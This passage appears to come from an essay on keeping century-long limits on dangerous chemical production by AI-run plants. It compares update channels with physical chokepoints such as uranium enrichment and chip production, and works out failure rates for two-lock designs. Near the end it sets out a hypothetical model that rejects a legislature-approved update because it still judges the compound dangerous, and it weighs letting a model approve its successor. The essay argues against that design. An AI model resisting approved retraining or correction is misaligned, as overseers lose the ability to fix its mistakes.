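| Moderate | 3% | 25% | 74% | 6% |
| Strict | 1% | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| Sealed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The right choice depends on which error does more damage. If lifting the limit would let somebody take an irreversible step, one wrong vote is enough to allow it, while keeping the limit by mistake only delays a benefit. This favours the strict rule. But if the forbidden compound turned out to be essential for a vaccine, people would die every year the limit remained.

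Hanson's point about habit makes strict rules look worse. If people who grow up under a limit come to see it as natural, later reviews will be less likely to correct a mistake. Suppose the chance of correcting a mistaken limit under the moderate rule starts at 25 percent and falls by a fifth after each review. The limit then has a 30 percent chance of surviving the century, compared with 6 percent if the chance of correction stayed at 25 percent for every review.

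An expiry date, like the one suggested for stop orders, would prevent a small group from keeping the limit in force forever, but such a group could then end the limit by blocking its renewal. Ord prefers rules that are very hard but not impossible to overturn, such as constitutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For the fleet, this would mean that a defined vote could lift the limit, but no executive, intruder or single government could. This is probably the best available compromise. People would then fight over the vote instead of the channel, and somebody could still rig the count or mislead the voters.

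All of this assumes that later generations will judge better than the present one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked MacAskill whether past moral progress might have been luck, in which case a thousand more years of change could easily make things worse. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't a random walk in general, but he conceded that good arguments are a weak force. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a paper unconnected to Ord or MacAskill, questions whether more time is the main thing people need. It argues that human flaws are the deeper problem, and that they would also affect people who build or supervise powerful AI. If so, the chances per review in the table's two columns might be much closer together than shown, and a century of reviews would mostly weaken good and bad limits alike.

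### Comparison with physical chokepoints

Governments already restrain some industries by controlling a physical thing that producers need. Uranium is the best-known example. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. The plants that raise this share are expensive and take years to build, and few countries have them. They can't be copied like software, so international inspectors have a limited number of sites to watch.

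The most advanced computer chips depend on a similar bottleneck, because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines needed to print them. Scarce inputs can also be chokepoints, as China's dominance of rare earth refining shows.

| Chokepoint | Why producers cannot easily avoid it | What gets past it | How quickly its holder can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update channel | Changing models is costly, and staff may have lost manual skills | Plants on other models, old copies, manual control | Within a day |
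| Enrichment plants | They take years to build and are hard to hide | Secret plants, material someone has already enriched | Slowly, since inspectors and governments must agree |
| Chip production | Very few companies can make the machines and the chips | Chips already sold | At once for new chips, never for old ones |
| Scarce inputs | Few mines or refineries produce them | Stockpiles, recycling, substitutes | Once users run out of stock |

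Physical chokepoints provide much better coverage than update channels, because they stop a plant whatever model it uses, and a thief who steals the software still has to obtain the material. They are also harder to capture all at once, because someone who takes over one enrichment plant does not control the others.

Physical chokepoints are less selective than an AI model. Enriching uranium for a reactor takes more than half the work of enriching it for a bomb, and the same machines do both, so inspectors have to keep watching how a country uses them. Physical chokepoints also exist only where nature or engineering happens to provide them. For example, a groundwater pollutant made from two common chemicals has no scarce ingredient to control.

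Physical chokepoints also weaken over time, but more slowly than update channels. Designs for uranium centrifuges have spread to countries that were not supposed to have them, and export limits on chips have encouraged China to develop its own. For a restraint meant to last a century, a sensible plan would use a physical chokepoint wherever one exists and rely on the update channel mainly for the details of the restraint.

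### Two locks on one product

Combining a model's restraint with physical control of a key input could be much safer than either alone. Suppose a forbidden product needs a special catalyst, a substance that makes the reaction run. A separate depot keeps the catalyst in sealed cartridges and issues one only with good reason. A plant then needs both the model's consent and a cartridge to make the product. Staff could bypass the model by switching to manual control, but they still couldn't run the reaction without a cartridge.

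Suppose the model wrongly consents in 5 percent of attempts, and the depot wrongly issues a cartridge in 2 percent. If the two fail independently, both fail in

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts to make the product, about one would succeed.

If the depot also runs on the developer's model, a single corrupted release could make the plants accept the order and the depot issue the cartridges. If this happened in 1 percent of attempts, and the overall failure rates stayed at 5 percent for the plants and 2 percent for the depot, both locks would fail in about 1.04 percent of attempts, ten times as often as before. If the plants wrongly consented every time the depot wrongly issued cartridges, both would fail in 2 percent. The shared model might also raise the depot's own failure rate. If that rate reached 5 percent, and the depot always failed when the plants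 did, the second lock would add nothing.

An inspector who tested each lock separately would still find failure rates of 5 and 2 percent in most of these cases. To find the danger, the inspector would have to check what the locks have in common. The depot might use a different model but get its orders through the same cloud company, or check requests against a database that the developer's model maintains. Its human staff might rely on the plant's model to explain why a request is urgent. The safest depot would use conventional controls, staff who report to another organization, and a way of confirming requests that no AI model can edit.

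Independent locks make correction harder. If people decide that the limit was a mistake, the developer has to change the model and the depot has to release the catalyst. If each would independently agree to 90 percent of justified changes, both would agree to 81 percent. A depot that never agreed would hold the kind of veto that worries Hanson.

### Refusal by the model's own judgement

Some people would prefer a safeguard that nobody controls. They think a model should refuse to help with a catastrophe because it judges the act to be wrong, even if its developer has instructed or updated it to comply. Every other protection fails if enough key holders are corrupt or afraid, but a model with firm values could still refuse.

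The model's own refusal would protect better against harmful instructions than against harmful updates. If an executive told the operator model to make a nerve agent, a well-trained model might well refuse. But an update replaces the weights, and with them whatever made the model refuse. To prevent that, the developer would have to either train values that survive later fine-tuning or let the current model approve or reject its successor. Someone with full access to the weights could probably undo the training, and letting the model decide would give it some control over the update channel.

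The main objection is that this takes away people's ability to correct the model. Suppose the model has learned to refuse the groundwater pollutant, and chemists later find that the compound is harmless and would save lives as a medicine. Legislators vote to allow it and the key holders sign the new version, but the old model rejects the update because it still judges the compound dangerous. Nobody could tell from the outside whether the model was resisting a captured channel or preserving a mistake. Its 400 copies could not serve as independent checks, because they share the same weights and if one is wrong, all of them probably are.

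MacAskill takes a similar position on moral questions in general. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, he says it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them produce arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgements or hand over decisions only gradually, over a very long time. Goldstein and Salib's liberal version of the long reflection gives AI even less authority, although they worry that an AI with unfamiliar ideals might then persuade hardly anyone.

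A narrower refusal avoids much of the problem. The model could refuse to take part in a few extreme acts, state its reason openly and record the order, without ever resisting being switched off, retrained or replaced. Someone who captured the channel could still remove the refusal, but would have to retrain the model instead of typing an instruction. This would take more time and probably more people, any of whom might warn the plants.
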